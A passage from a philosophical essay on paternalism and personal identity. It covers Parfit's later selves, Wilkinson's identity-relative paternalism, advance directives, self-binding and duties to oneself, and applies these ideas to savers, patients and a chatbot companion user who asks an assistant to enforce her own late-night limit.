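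They could also abandon the single trait and use Parfit's measure. Parfit treats a criminal's later self as similar to an accomplice, who may deserve less punishment than the criminal or none at all. He imagines a winner of the Nobel Peace Prize who confesses at ninety that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl when he was twenty. The example involves one man who deserves less punishment than he once did, not a second, innocent person. But Parfit's measure does not support Regan's conclusion about helmets. Unless the accident changes the motorcyclist drastically, he will have nearly all the memories, loyalties and opinions he had a week earlier, so he will still be closely connected to the man who chose to ride without a helmet.

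Fatal accidents are a greater difficulty. On Regan's account, the accident brings the later self into existence and injures him. If the rider dies instantly, there is no later self, so the rider has harmed nobody else. Kogan accepted this implication for suicide, which he called "a purely self-regarding action". Ten points out that it also applies to any activity that risks sudden death, or brain damage so severe that the victim can never form new values. The state could then intervene to prevent a broken leg but not an instantly fatal injury.

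Ten goes on to argue that helmet laws might increase harm to others. Helmets do not prevent accidents, but they save some riders who would otherwise have died. On Regan's and Kogan's account, riders who die harm only themselves, but a rider who survives with injuries and regrets the risk has harmed another person, his later self.

Ten calls this implication inescapable, but it depends on how many deaths and serious injuries helmets prevent. Suppose that, among riders who crash without helmets, twenty die and thirty survive with serious injuries. If helmets saved fifteen of the twenty, all badly hurt, and protected ten of the thirty from serious injury, the number of badly hurt survivors would rise from thirty to thirty-five. If helmets protected twenty of the thirty, it would fall to twenty-five. Even then, under the theory, the fifteen saved lives would count against the law, which is hard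 to accept.

These objections are much weaker when the harm comes slowly. Ten allows that we can harm people who do not exist yet, as polluters harm future generations. He notes that those generations will exist whether or not anyone pollutes, while the motorcyclist's later self will exist only if there is an accident, though he is unsure whether this difference matters. The smoker's later self is more like the future generations. The smoker will change over fifty years whether or not he smokes, so when he becomes ill there is already a later self for the illness to harm, or even kill. Someone who relies on the argument about later selves can therefore object to fatal risks that take decades to materialise, but needs another argument, such as Parfit's impartial one, to object to risks of sudden death.

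### Korsgaard on acting as one person

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, grants for the sake of argument that Parfit is right about what a person consists of, but denies that this determines how we should regard our own futures. She argues that our reasons for treating ourselves as one person over time are practical.

Korsgaard starts with a person at a single moment. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the nerves that join the two halves of the brain, and one man with a divided brain tried to hug his wife with one arm and push her away with the other. If the two halves cannot settle on one action, neither can achieve anything. Korsgaard argues that each of us is one agent at any given time because we have to act and have only one body to act with, and that this unity does not require a soul.

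Korsgaard then extends the argument over time. Careers and friendships last for years, and even habits that people keep up for their health would make no sense if someone else were going to take over. To choose such things, people must already identify with the person who will carry them on. She therefore doubts that the idea of a "merely present self" with its own interests makes sense. She prefers to compare a person with a state rather than a nation. A nation becomes a state when its citizens adopt a way of making decisions and acting together. For practical purposes, people must then treat the state's identity as more definite than a nation's.

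On her view, it also matters who brings about a change. "You are not a different person just because you are very different," she writes. A man who chooses to overcome his cowardice remains himself, even if he uses medication to do it, but he may not remain himself if a surgeon changes his character without asking him.

If Korsgaard is right, an adult who smokes is neglecting a future he has to identify with in order to lead a life at all, not harming someone else. That gives him a reason to quit, but it does not give other people grounds to stop him under the harm principle.

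Anomaly (2008) replies in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* that a rewarding project may last only a few weeks, and a meaningful relationship only months or years. The need to act over time therefore shows that an agent must last as long as a project, which may be much less than a lifetime. Korsgaard could answer that people's projects overlap, so there is never a clean break between one agent and the next. But overlapping projects provide only continuity, which Parfit already accepts, and a smoker of twenty may still have no project in common with the patient he becomes at seventy.

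Korsgaard also objects that Parfit moves from facts about identity to claims about what we have reason to do. Anomaly answers that Parfit starts from people's existing reason to promote their own good and uses the facts about identity to decide how far that reason extends.

Even if Parfit's critics lose this argument, they can still defend liberty by saying that people own all their successive selves and are entitled to shape them. *Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers* considers this defence in the case of a recovered alcoholic's adult child, who takes up drinking and fifty years later has liver failure and depression. It replies that people make each choice at a particular time, so we have to ask which self is the owner. Paternalists face a similar question, because the later self cannot yet speak. If the drinker has no authority to decide for that self, they must explain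 why anyone else does.

### Like another person, or literally another person?

Parfit claims that we should not do to our later selves what it would be wrong to do to other people. He does not make the stronger claim that a later self literally is someone else. He says that the boy imposes the risk of an early death on himself, and he warns readers not to take talk of successive selves "too literally". He compares such talk to the way historians divide England's history into Anglo-Saxon, Medieval and Tudor England. It suits only lives with a sharp break in them, and most people change too gradually for anyone to say where one self ends.

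The moral claim alone does not bring imprudence under the harm principle. Whether someone is harming others is a yes-or-no question, while connectedness comes in degrees. Regan gets a definite answer by calling the later self a different person for certain purposes, and most of Ten's objections arise from that step. In *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories*, Suikkanen finds a related problem in Parfit's later defense of moral theories that seem to need a determinate notion of personal identity. A defender of the moral claim could instead revise the harm principle so that protection varies with how much a person will change, as the medical ethicist Dominic Wilkinson has proposed.

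*The Just Soul* (2014) argues that a person's different selves have a much more intimate relationship than two separate people do, and may therefore coerce and restrain each other much more often. So even if we think of the saver at thirty and the saver at fifty as two parties, the younger may perhaps lock up the money for decades to keep the older from spending it, though a stranger could not.

The argument from weak connectedness has little bearing on the novelist, who will face the consequences of resigning within days. It may not apply much to the companion user either. If she loses her friends over the next year or two, she will still be closely connected to the person who let them go, unless the habit has changed her deeply. The saver's choice does affect someone remote from him, but Parfit might consider his reason good. He wants to make sure he has money left at seventy, and the person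 most likely to spend it first is himself at fifty, who is also one of his later selves.

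## Protecting later selves in proportion to how much a person changes

If the links between a person now and the same person later can vary in strength, perhaps others should protect the later self more when the links are weaker. *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism* (Wilkinson, 2023) develops this idea for patients who refuse medical treatment. Wilkinson assumes that the patients can understand and weigh what their doctors tell them, so weak paternalism gives no reason to overrule them. Any case for doing so has to rest on what happens to them later.

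### Three refusals, and the same refusals by someone else

James is in his late fifties and in poor health. He refuses a COVID-19 vaccine because he believes it contains a tracking microchip. Jenny is pregnant, and her baby is lying sideways in the womb, which makes a home birth very dangerous for both of them. Influenced by an online forum, she plans to give birth at home without professional help and rules out a caesarean. John, now fifty, was briefly infatuated in his twenties with a novel whose hero makes decisions by rolling dice. Based on some dice rolls, he made an advance directive, which tells doctors how to treat a patient who can no longer decide, and used it to refuse resuscitation if his heart stops. He gave up the dice long ago but never looked at the directive again, and he has just collapsed at a party.

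Doctors would argue with James and Jenny, but Wilkinson thinks they would probably respect all three refusals. He then changes the cases so that someone else makes each decision. James now has an intellectual disability and cannot speak, and his mother refuses the vaccine because she believes it contains microchips. Jenny lacks the capacity to decide where to give birth, and a judge who has been taking part in natural-childbirth forums decides that she should give birth at home, unattended. John's husband, who has just discovered the novel, rolls a die and asks the other guests not to call an ambulance.

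Nearly everyone would overrule the mother, the judge and the husband because they would be harming another person. Wilkinson doubts that the two sets of cases are so different. John at fifty has little in common with the young man who rolled the dice, and it is not obvious why that young man's whim should count for so much more than his husband's whim.

In a reply whose abstract is on PhilArchive, the philosopher David Birks points to two possible differences: the special duties people have to their relatives, and how a decision bears on the decision-maker's own autonomous life. James's mother is his carer, so we expect her to decide for his good, but we do not demand this of James when he decides for himself. Unlike his mother, James is also running his own life when he makes the decision. Both differences seem smaller in John's case, because his directive governs a life that the young man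 who signed it had barely imagined.

### Why distance matters

Wilkinson considers two rules that might follow from Parfit's view. Time-neutral paternalism would stop people from doing to themselves, now or later, whatever it would be wrong to do to others. It would overrule James, Jenny and John alike. Identity-relative paternalism applies only when the connections between the present and the future self have weakened. It gives little reason to overrule James, who might fall ill within weeks and would still be much the same man. It gives more reason to overrule John. Jenny comes in between, since only a short time separates her from the harm, but becoming a parent or losing a baby can change a person profoundly. (Her case is also less pure than the others, because she is endangering her baby as well as herself.)

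Wilkinson holds that the moral reason to avoid harming oneself stays the same however remote the later self is. Parfit called imprudence wrong because it adds to suffering and because people may have duties to themselves, and these grounds apply to next week as much as to forty years from now. The person's self-interested reason to avoid the harm fades as the connections to the later self weaken, and Wilkinson says that weak connections "unmask" the moral reason, which was already there.

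To justify intervention, Wilkinson has to weigh self-interested reasons against moral ones. James wrongly believes that he is better off without the vaccine, but his doctors must still weigh this judgement against the harm they foresee. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick could find no way to balance self-interest against the impartial good. If there is none, doctors may as well let the patient decide every time, as they do now. Parfit later argued that people can compare the two, though only roughly, and that strong impartial reasons can outweigh weak self-interested ones. For example, a passer-by has more reason to save a drowning child than to save an expensive suit. Wilkinson concludes that we should defer to people about harms that are close to them, and give the moral reasons more weight as the later self becomes more remote.

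This conclusion also assumes that people's authority to decide shrinks along with their reason to care about their future selves. Mill deferred to people because he thought they usually know their own interests best and develop by choosing, not because their self-interested reasons were strong. The first ground is weaker for decisions about the distant future, since a man of twenty-five knows little about himself at fifty. But it is weaker because he is ignorant, and someone who foresaw the change in himself could still claim the right to decide.

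### From Cain's liver to the final principle

Wilkinson revises his rule after considering two brothers. Abel will probably die without a liver transplant. Cain is the only suitable relative who could donate part of his liver, at fairly low risk to himself, and he declines. We would not force him to donate, even though it would prevent severe harm to Abel. Wilkinson thinks the same arguably goes for blood, which people ought to give but should not be forced to give.

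An act can be wrong without anyone being justified in preventing it. Wilkinson's final principle is that we should stop people from doing something to weakly connected future selves only if we would be justified in stopping them from doing it to others. This protects Jenny from a forced caesarean. Even if the bereaved mother she may become counted fully as another person, we would not force major surgery on one person for the sake of another. Less intrusive measures might be justified. If a state may require vaccination to protect other people, it might also require a vaccine against the virus that causes cervical cancer, because the cancer would come much later.

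Wilkinson adds that doctors may refuse a treatment that would harm a third party, and so might also decline one that would harm a future self. Declining is easier to justify than compelling, as it was for the assistant asked to draft the trust deed, because only operating on Jenny by force would override her control of her own body. The surgeon also has a say in which operations she performs. But doctors already decline operations that they expect to do more harm than good, and they don't need a theory of later selves to do so. The principle adds most when a treatment benefits the patient now but harms her decades later, and she is content to accept that harm.

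### One self or two?

In *Paternalism, with and without identity*, Saunders presents Wilkinson with a dilemma. If the present and future selves are different individuals, interference may be permissible, but it is not paternalism, because it protects someone else. If they are the same individual, interference is paternalism, but it cannot be justified on the ground that the selves are distinct.

The first half of the dilemma is mostly about what the word "paternalistic" covers. Wilkinson himself says that a reductionist could just as plausibly deny that such interventions are paternalistic. In *Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers*, Kyle van Oosterum adds that people often act for several reasons. A mother who keeps her son from drinking may do it both for his sake and for the sake of the man he will become, and her act is still paternalistic.

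The second half is more serious. Saunders notes that Wilkinson may escape it by following Parfit and denying that identity is all or nothing. John can then be only partly the man who signed the directive. But Wilkinson then cannot fully apply the harm principle, which Mill wrote for people who are wholly distinct. Wilkinson can claim only that John's case is similar enough to harm to others to deserve some of the same treatment.

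Van Oosterum also replies to the claim that the younger John owns all his successive selves. He asks which self is the owner, and he argues that favouring one self's chance to shape a life over a later self's would be "chronologically unfair", a phrase he borrows from John Rawls. This is a good reply, but it counts equally against a later self who claims to own the series. Someone has to decide at twenty whether to drink, and only the twenty-year-old is there to do it. She may be more like a guardian than an owner. We hold guardians to account for gross neglect, but we do not replace them whenever we would have chosen differently.

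Van Oosterum appeals to later selves more cautiously than Wilkinson does. He thinks the fact that a choice will harm and greatly change the chooser weakens our reason against interfering, but isn't itself a reason to interfere. Similarly, a half-price offer on coffee strengthens a coffee drinker's reason to visit a café but gives no reason to someone who dislikes coffee. Other facts, such as how much the person's goal matters to them, can strengthen the reason against interfering. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion would therefore keep strong protection, much stronger than John's in the dice case, even if her faith might fade by the time she was sixty.

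### Kidneys, oboes and fatal choices

In one of the commentaries that the Journal of Medical Ethics published with Wilkinson's article, Charlotte Garstman, Sterre de Jong and Justin Bernstein ask whether his principle would prohibit self-sacrifice. If a woman gives a kidney to a stranger, her later self will have one kidney and a somewhat higher risk of kidney failure. We would certainly stop her from taking a kidney from somebody else, so it seems we should stop her from taking one from her later self.

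Wilkinson could answer that the operation and its immediate dangers fall on a woman closely connected to the one who consented. Only the later risk falls on a remote self, and it is small. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because we do not let people impose even small risks of kidney failure on unwilling strangers to save a life. Parfit condemned great harm to oneself only when there was "no good reason" for it, and Wilkinson's principle probably needs a similar clause.

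In *Identity-Relative Paternalism is Internally Incoherent*, Schantz describes an oboist with a fatal illness that is destroying her hearing and dexterity. A drug would let her go on playing but shorten her life by some months. If she takes it, she may come to wish she had had more time with her family. If she refuses it, she may find her last months joyless without music. Schantz argues that identity-relative paternalism would require preventing both choices, and that nearly every important decision is like this.

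The charge of incoherence seems too strong. When a doctor must choose between two risky treatments for an unconscious patient, we ask which is more likely to help. If nobody can tell, we accept a reasonable choice, even though either could hurt him. Changing her mind about one priority would also leave most of the oboist's other connections intact. Schantz's further argument, that it is nearly impossible to predict how a major event will affect someone's values, is harder to answer. A serious illness may lead one person to prize independence and another to value being looked after. If we can't tell which later self will exist, we can't say much about what would harm it.

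The principle is also more permissive of fatal choices than of some that are less bad. Ten found the same difficulty in the argument for helmet laws. If James catches COVID-19 and dies, the only person harmed is a man very close to the one who refused the vaccine. If he survives with severe brain damage, he has harmed a remote later self. Wilkinson admits that this is surprising, and that for the same reason his view would not support a ban on assisted suicide, even for a patient whose future life would be worth living. Appealing to the old man James might become does not remove the difficulty, because if James dies, that old man never exists and so nobody has harmed him.

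Jenny's case raises a related puzzle. If losing her baby transforms her, a safe hospital birth would have produced a different later self, and it is unclear that the grieving one is worse off than she would otherwise have been. Wilkinson replies that she is still physically and psychologically continuous enough with her earlier self to regret her choice as a harm to herself. That is plausible, but it relies on a unity between her earlier and later selves that he treats as weak when he argues for intervening.

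### Old advance directives

Wilkinson concedes that no clear boundary separates near selves from far ones, but replies that judging how bad a harm is also involves vague degrees. For advance directives, officials could at least draw a rough line. He suggests that a directive could lose its binding force if nobody has reviewed it for a certain period. Doctors would then treat it like the views of a close relative, as relevant but not decisive.

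The law in England and Wales relies on conduct instead of age. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an advance decision is not valid if the person has since done anything "clearly inconsistent" with it. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* give the example of a former Jehovah's Witness. A man like John, who merely lost interest in dice, is a harder case because a court might not think that clear enough. Kitzinger (2025), writing about a case in the Court of Protection, also discusses behaviour after someone has lost the capacity to decide.

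That question arises most often with dementia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a hypothetical woman who values her intellect and asks doctors not to prolong her life if she develops Alzheimer's disease. Once she has it, she no longer cares about her intellect but enjoys gardening and music. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would follow her earlier wishes, because only her earlier self could direct her own life. Agnieszka Jaworska would give authority to the woman's present interests as long as she still values things, even if she needs help to act on them. Walsh's *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* reports that most philosophers side with the earlier self but that clinical practice favours the later one.

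Wilkinson mostly leaves dementia aside because the later self's lack of capacity complicates the case, but he suggests that doctors might follow the patient's earlier wishes by default and override them when they would clearly harm the later self, for example by denying her pain relief.

Studies of patients' wishes show that some change quickly. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Poor health, distress and a mistaken idea of their prognosis were among the factors linked to change. Other wishes are more stable. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks and found that at least 80% kept a stable view of how much comfort,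 independence and three other aims mattered to them. Only 61% did so for extending life, the aim most relevant to a refusal of resuscitation.

These findings support reviewing directives often, but they are poor evidence that people become remote later selves. A patient who wants aggressive treatment on a good day and comfort on a bad one has changed her mind without changing her character. If preferences changed mainly because people gradually became different, longer studies should have found more change. Among the better studies in the review, Murali and colleagues found no association between change and length of follow-up, though they found more change when researchers asked more often. There were only fifteen such studies, and the longest lasted six years, so they provide little evidence about a directive as old as John's.

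### The principle and the three users

Wilkinson's principle gives little support for interfering with the novelist or the companion user, because both remain strongly connected to their later selves over days or months. Anyone who wants to intervene with the companion user needs to show that her use is compulsive or that the company is exploiting her, and neither argument depends on later selves.

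The principle fits the saver better, because his trust will bind him for decades. To apply it, we can imagine a guardian who locks up another man's savings on the same terms. A court might well approve if the terms protected the man from his own extravagance, but not if they left him unable to pay for care when he fell ill. So the principle counts more against a trust that doesn't allow withdrawals in an emergency than against irrevocable trusts in general. It also suggests that an assistant could decline to draft a trust that doesn't allow them.

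Protecting later selves in proportion to how much a person changes still depends on which later self needs protecting. The saver may want opposite things from the trust at fifty and at seventy. Both later selves are remote from the man of thirty, and he cannot use the principle to decide which of them to favour.

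## Which self decides: promises, regret and binding oneself in advance

When someone's wishes conflict over time, as the saver's may at fifty and at seventy, the simplest rule is to follow the latest wish, and we usually do. Parfit imagines a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order. The general then orders them to retreat. Parfit thinks they should follow the later order.

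But the saver's wishes at fifty don't settle the matter merely because they are more recent than the ones he had when he signed. He may want something different again at seventy, and if he gets the money at fifty just because he wants it then, he may get it at the expense of his older self.

### The young Russian and his wife

Parfit's main example is a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only "his corrupted later self".

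In middle age the husband does ask, and tells his wife that he releases her from her promise. Parfit supposes that she believes, like most people, that anyone of sound mind can release others from promises they made to him. She can still consistently refuse if she thinks that she made her promise to the young man she married, and that he no longer exists to release her. Her position is then like that of someone who promised a friend, now dead, to help his children.

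Parfit responds to the worry that people could escape any obligation by announcing that they had become a new self. If a man said that only his past self had robbed the bank that morning, we could answer that the man himself did it. The wife's belief, by contrast, is sincere and rests on a large change in her husband.

Parfit explains how the wife could feel bound by her promise, but he does not show that the young man had the authority to bind his middle-aged self. The young man had not yet inherited the land, so the more his middle-aged self resembles another person, the more he was giving away someone else's inheritance. If he is still much the same person, he can more easily release his wife from the promise. The peasants may have a better claim to the land than either of them, but then she should refuse for the peasants' sake, whatever she promised.

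The husband's own commitments may also have weakened. In his 1973 essay, Parfit asks whether a later self starts "with a clean slate", and says his view of identity supports answering yes. The middle-aged man might then owe nothing to his youthful ideals, while his wife still owes something to the young man who held them.

### Ulysses and the slave

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast, plug their own ears with wax, and ignore him if he begs to be untied. This is the best-known case of self-binding, which means deliberately limiting one's own later options. Parfit compares it with a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. Unlike the middle-aged Russian, both men have clouded judgement when they beg, Ulysses because of the song and the smoker because of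 addiction, so the friend can refuse the smoker without any theory of later selves.

While he is tied to the mast, Ulysses has less freedom than most slaves because he cannot move. Yet he seems to exercise his autonomy by having himself tied up, while a person who signs the slavery contract that Mill would not enforce seems to destroy theirs. So the amount of restraint at any one moment cannot explain the difference.

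Part of the explanation is that the ropes serve two things Ulysses himself wants, to hear the song and to get home alive, while a slave's obedience serves whatever his master turns out to want. It also matters who can undo the arrangement. The sailors gain nothing by keeping their captain tied up and need him once they are past the rocks, but a master loses his slave by freeing him.

Irreversibility cannot be the whole objection to slavery contracts, because it would also apply to Ulysses. He cannot undo the knots while the Sirens are singing, and the ropes would be useless if he could. But he is bound only until the ship has passed, and then he can decide again with a clear head. A slave has no right to leave, even after twenty years of calm reflection.

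The Russian's arrangement serves his own ideals, just as the ropes serve Ulysses's own aims. But the Russian expects to change his mind, while Ulysses expects only a lapse, after which he will want what he wanted before. Binding oneself against a lapse protects one's considered judgement, but binding oneself against a change of mind puts an earlier considered judgement above a later one, and the order in which they were made isn't enough to justify that.

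If the saver wants the money in his trust at fifty for a gambling spree, he is like Ulysses, but if he wants to spend it on something he has newly come to care about, he is more like the Russian. A lock that nobody can open would keep the money from him in both cases, which is another reason to let a trustee release it.

### Can people owe something to themselves?

Ulysses relied on his crew, and the Russian on his wife, but if a person could owe something directly to their later self, that self would have a claim even when nobody else had promised anything. The American philosopher Marcus Singer argued in 1959 that this is impossible. Muñoz's *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* sets out Singer's three premises. If one person has a duty to another, the other has a right against them. Anyone who has a right can give it up and so release the other person. Nobody can release himself from a duty.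 A duty to oneself is therefore impossible, because the person who had it could release himself at will, which the third premise rules out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* compares such a duty to a prison with an open gate.

Paul Schofield, whose book *Duty to Self* appeared in 2021, replies that some duties to oneself cannot be waived in time. He argues that to waive a duty, a person must take up the perspective of whoever is affected, at the time they are affected. A twenty-year-old smoker cannot yet take up the perspective he will have when he is ill at sixty. By the time he can, he has already smoked the cigarettes. Schofield does not need Parfit's view of identity, because he assumes the smoker is the same person throughout. Baehni (2023) quotes his claim that conflicts between one person's interests at different times parallel conflicts between people.

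Schofield thinks the state may sometimes enforce these duties. According to Muñoz's *Review of Duty to Self, by Paul Schofield*, he would let it prevent people from irreparably damaging their future bodies by smoking, limit borrowing so that people do not force themselves to work late in life to pay for earlier pleasures, and outlaw slavery contracts. He also thinks that people who cripple their later choices, as the young Russian does, violate a duty to themselves.

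Muñoz objects that this makes present consent too weak. Suppose a patient lets a dentist sedate him and take out his wisdom teeth, to spare himself worse pain later. He will be groggy and immobile during the operation. If he cannot now consent to what happens to him in half an hour, he wrongs himself by agreeing, and it is unclear how the dentist could have his permission. Schofield could answer that the patient may still change his mind before the operation starts. Muñoz grants this in his review, but it shows only that a later refusal overrides earlier consent, not that the earlier consent was worthless.

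Kanygina (2021), in *Duties to Oneself and Their Alleged Incoherence*, raises a related problem. An operation would cause a patient 100 units of pain now and prevent 600 units later, 60 for each of ten later perspectives. If we compare perspectives one at a time, the present one has the strongest complaint, because 100 is more than 60. The patient would then have no duty to have the operation, and having it would be at most a generous sacrifice. This seems wrong, since the operation would obviously be sensible.

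Fatal choices are a problem for Schofield's view, as they were for Regan's, because someone who dies has no later perspective from which to object. Schofield could count perspectives that would have existed, but Muñoz argues that we might then also owe it to merely possible people to create them, if they would be happy.

A weaker version of Schofield's claim avoids the problem about the dentist. People can consent on behalf of their later selves, but their consent should carry less authority when the later self will bear most of the harm and have no chance to withdraw. This would reduce the authority of the smoker's consent but not the patient's, because the patient soon benefits from the operation.

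Muñoz prefers to give up Singer's third premise. A student who can drop a class at any time still has to attend until she drops it, so being able to free oneself is different from being free already. He admits the drawback that a duty people can waive whenever they like gives them no reason to comply with it. Suppose you promise a friend a lift from the airport, and you know she would happily let you off if you rang. The promise gives you a reason not to abandon her without ringing, but no reason to drive to the airport.

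Kanygina makes waiving a duty harder by arguing that people release themselves from it only if they do so autonomously, which requires them to endorse the decision on reflection. In her example, a medical student called Bob violates the duty not to harm himself gratuitously when he injects himself with an experimental drug to impress his senior colleagues, against his better judgement. Saloni, the project's leading scientist, releases herself from that duty when she injects the same drug because she has one test left and thinks the result is worth the risk.

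This matches how we treat consent between people, since a drunk creditor cannot validly cancel a debt. It also limits how far the duty protects a later self. A smoker who calmly accepts the risk of cancer has released himself, as Saloni did, so the duty restrains only people whose decisions are impaired, and weak paternalism already covers them.

### People whose ends will change

A stronger argument for protecting the later self concerns people who choose calmly but will come to value different things. Mill's point that people know their own interests best is weaker for the distant future, and people who have watched many others grow old may predict a young woman's later values better than she can. Two other objections to paternalism, that living by one's own values is part of a good life and that overriding someone's judgement is disrespectful, are also weaker here. If she spends everything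 at twenty-five, she lives by her present values but may be unable to live by her later ones. Someone who makes her save need not think her present values are mistaken, only that they will change.

This argument shows that the interests behind the objections lie on both sides, so we have to compare what she would lose at each age. It does not show that the later values should win. We also usually can't predict how a particular person will change. The argument is most convincing when the possible harm is severe and the change is common, as with poverty in old age.

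In *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, Viganò (2023) argues that when people don't know what their later selves will want, they should preserve things like health, education, an adequate income and basic freedoms, which they would need to pursue almost any set of principles. A young athlete may devote herself to her sport, but she should also get an education in case she later wants another career. Viganò adapts Joel Feinberg's idea that a child has a right not to have her parents close off important options before she grows up. Feinberg refused to extend this right to an adult's future self, because he thought an adult's present autonomy takes precedence over her probable future good.

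Viganò limits what the present and later selves owe each other. The athlete need not keep every option open, because her present self has an equal claim to pursue its own principles. If her core principles change, her later self is free to abandon her earlier plans. On this view, the middle-aged Russian does nothing wrong by giving up his socialism. The saver may have a duty to save for old age, but he should leave himself enough to live on in the meantime.

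The philosopher Matej Cíbik applies a similar concern to tattoos. In his example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, eighteen-year-old Amy covers her face, neck and hands with tattoos of a pop star. Cíbik thinks she acts wrongly because she commits her later self to displaying a devotion that will probably fade. The encyclopedia replies that people also sacrifice later options when they move to another country for love, and that such choices are part of any life worth living. Viganò's standard would probably allow Amy some freedom here, because the tattoos may keep her from getting some jobs but do not take away her health, her education or her freedom to change.

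### Regret and later approval

A person's later regret is ambiguous evidence for settling these conflicts. A man who loses money on a reasonable investment may regret making it and still think he was right to take the risk. Another may come to reject the values that led him to invest. Only the second man disagrees with his earlier self, and his later view may be the mistaken one.

Later approval can mislead too. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) examines the common inference from "I'll be glad I did it" to "I should do it". The inference seems to work when she decides to stay in and write instead of going to a film. It fails as a reason to take a drug that would make her ruin her life and feel happy about it, because her gladness would be unreasonable.

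Cases are harder when the later gladness is reasonable. Harman describes a girl of fourteen who is thinking of having a baby. She correctly predicts that she would love the child and be glad to have had him. But if she waits until she is older, she will probably be glad of that instead, so the same reasoning supports both having a child now and waiting. Her gladness would come largely from loving a particular child, whom she doesn't yet have when she decides. It is therefore poor evidence that having him at fourteen was the better choice.

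In another of Harman's cases, someone who does not mind being lazy and likes to challenge authority considers joining the Army Reserves. The army would make this person tough and respectful of authority, and make them value those traits. Harman rejects the inference here as well. The recruit would be judging the decision by values it had produced.

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some choices are transformative, meaning that they lead to experiences people cannot imagine beforehand and that change what they care about. If becoming a parent is like this, nobody can choose it rationally by picturing what it would be like. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, doubts that parenthood is so hard to imagine, and argues that even if it is, a woman can rely on what parents tell her. She also considers the objection that parents' testimony is unreliable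 because they are glad that their children exist. A prospective parent may therefore learn more by asking parents how they spend their evenings than by asking whether they are glad they had children.

People may also approve of an arrangement because they have adjusted their wishes to what it allows. Philosophers call such wishes adapted preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Thomas Hill's example of a wife who devotes herself entirely to serving her husband because she believes this is a woman's proper role. She may be content and regret nothing. A slave who had learned to want only what his master gave him might likewise approve of his contract, but we would not conclude that he had been right to sign it.

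Something similar could happen to the companion user. If she loses touch with her friends, she may find at forty that she prefers the chatbot and that other people tire her. Her contentment would be real and would count towards how well her life was going. But it would be weak evidence that she had chosen well, because the habit would have shaped the preferences she used to judge it. On the other hand, marriage and education also change what people want, so a critic cannot dismiss every contented user as merely having adapted. It would help to know whether she could still have friends if she wanted them, and whether she remembers accurately what having them was like.

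A person's earlier attitudes are not automatically better evidence of what they value. Ben-Moshe describes Mr. R., who once told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. Two years later, a fall from a horse paralyses him from the neck down. Within days, with full capacity to decide, he asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. An intern thinks the trauma has distorted his judgement and that his earlier statement shows what he really values. But Mr. R. had no experience of paralysis when he made that statement, and he has had only a few days of it when he makes the request. After some months he would know much more, but waiting would mean keeping him on the ventilator against his will.

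### A request at midnight

The companion user discussed earlier wants an assistant to enforce her own limit. She has been staying up until two and going to work exhausted, so on Sunday afternoon she tells it not to chat with her as a companion after eleven at night, even if she asks. At midnight on Wednesday she asks it to chat anyway, because she is lonely and cannot sleep.

The best case for honoring Sunday's request is that she foresaw this situation and decided what should happen in it. Loneliness and sleeplessness kept her up before, so mentioning them at midnight gives the assistant no new reason to relent. The restriction is narrow, serves her own purpose and lasts only until morning, when she can cancel it. If the assistant relents whenever she asks, she is like the driver whose friend will always let him off, and Sunday's instruction gives her no reason to go to bed. She may also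 be unable to endorse the midnight request on reflection, in which case Kanygina would say she has not released herself.

The assistant also isn't imposing its own idea of her good. According to LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026), the philosopher Jonathan Parry argues that competent people have a right to control how others may use their good, much as they control the use of their bodies and property. She used that right on Sunday when she asked for this kind of help.

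The best case for granting the midnight request is that the companion user is a competent adult changing her own instruction. The Russian's wife could say that the man she made her promise to no longer existed, but the companion user has hardly changed in three days. She is still the person to whom the assistant is committed, and such a person can normally release the other party from the commitment. Someone who is tired and lonely may still be able to decide, and the assistant has little evidence about whether she is. She also knows something about Wednesday night that she could not have known on Sunday. One more late night is a small harm compared with shipwreck, and she is the one who has to get through the hours until morning.

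On an ordinary night, Sunday's request has the better claim, because she made it for ordinary nights. It has much less authority if something she did not foresee has happened, such as a death in the family, and it should never keep her from getting help if she is in danger. The assistant can ask on Sunday what should count as an exception, so that it does not have to diagnose her at midnight. It could also let her cancel the rule at any hour, with effect from the next morning, so that she keeps control of the rule but cannot drop it on impulse.

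By Thursday morning, she can compare a night when the assistant refused with nights when it did not. In a few hours she has not acquired new values, as the recruit would in the army, or a child to love. Her regret or approval is therefore much better evidence than in Harman's cases, especially if it stays the same over several weeks. She has reason to keep the rule if she is usually grateful, but she should drop it if she lies awake anyway or opens a different chatbot.

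## Treating one user's successive selves as separate parties under the Pareto criterion

The companion user's late nights follow a pattern that economists have studied for decades. Each evening she gains something immediately and is worse off for it the next day, and each evening the trade seems worthwhile. Economists often analyse such behaviour with a multi-self model, which divides a life into periods and treats the person during each period (a time-slice, or self) as a separate party with its own preferences. They can then apply to one person the tests they designed for groups, including the Pareto criterion, which requires that a change make at least one party better off and no party worse off.

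Economists call the damage a person does to their own later selves an "internality". *Internalities and Paternalism* (Rasmusen, 2012) explains that the word is based on "externality", the term for effects that people have on others, such as smoke from a factory. The model shows what would follow if later selves were other parties, but it doesn't settle whether they are.

### One indulgence and a habit

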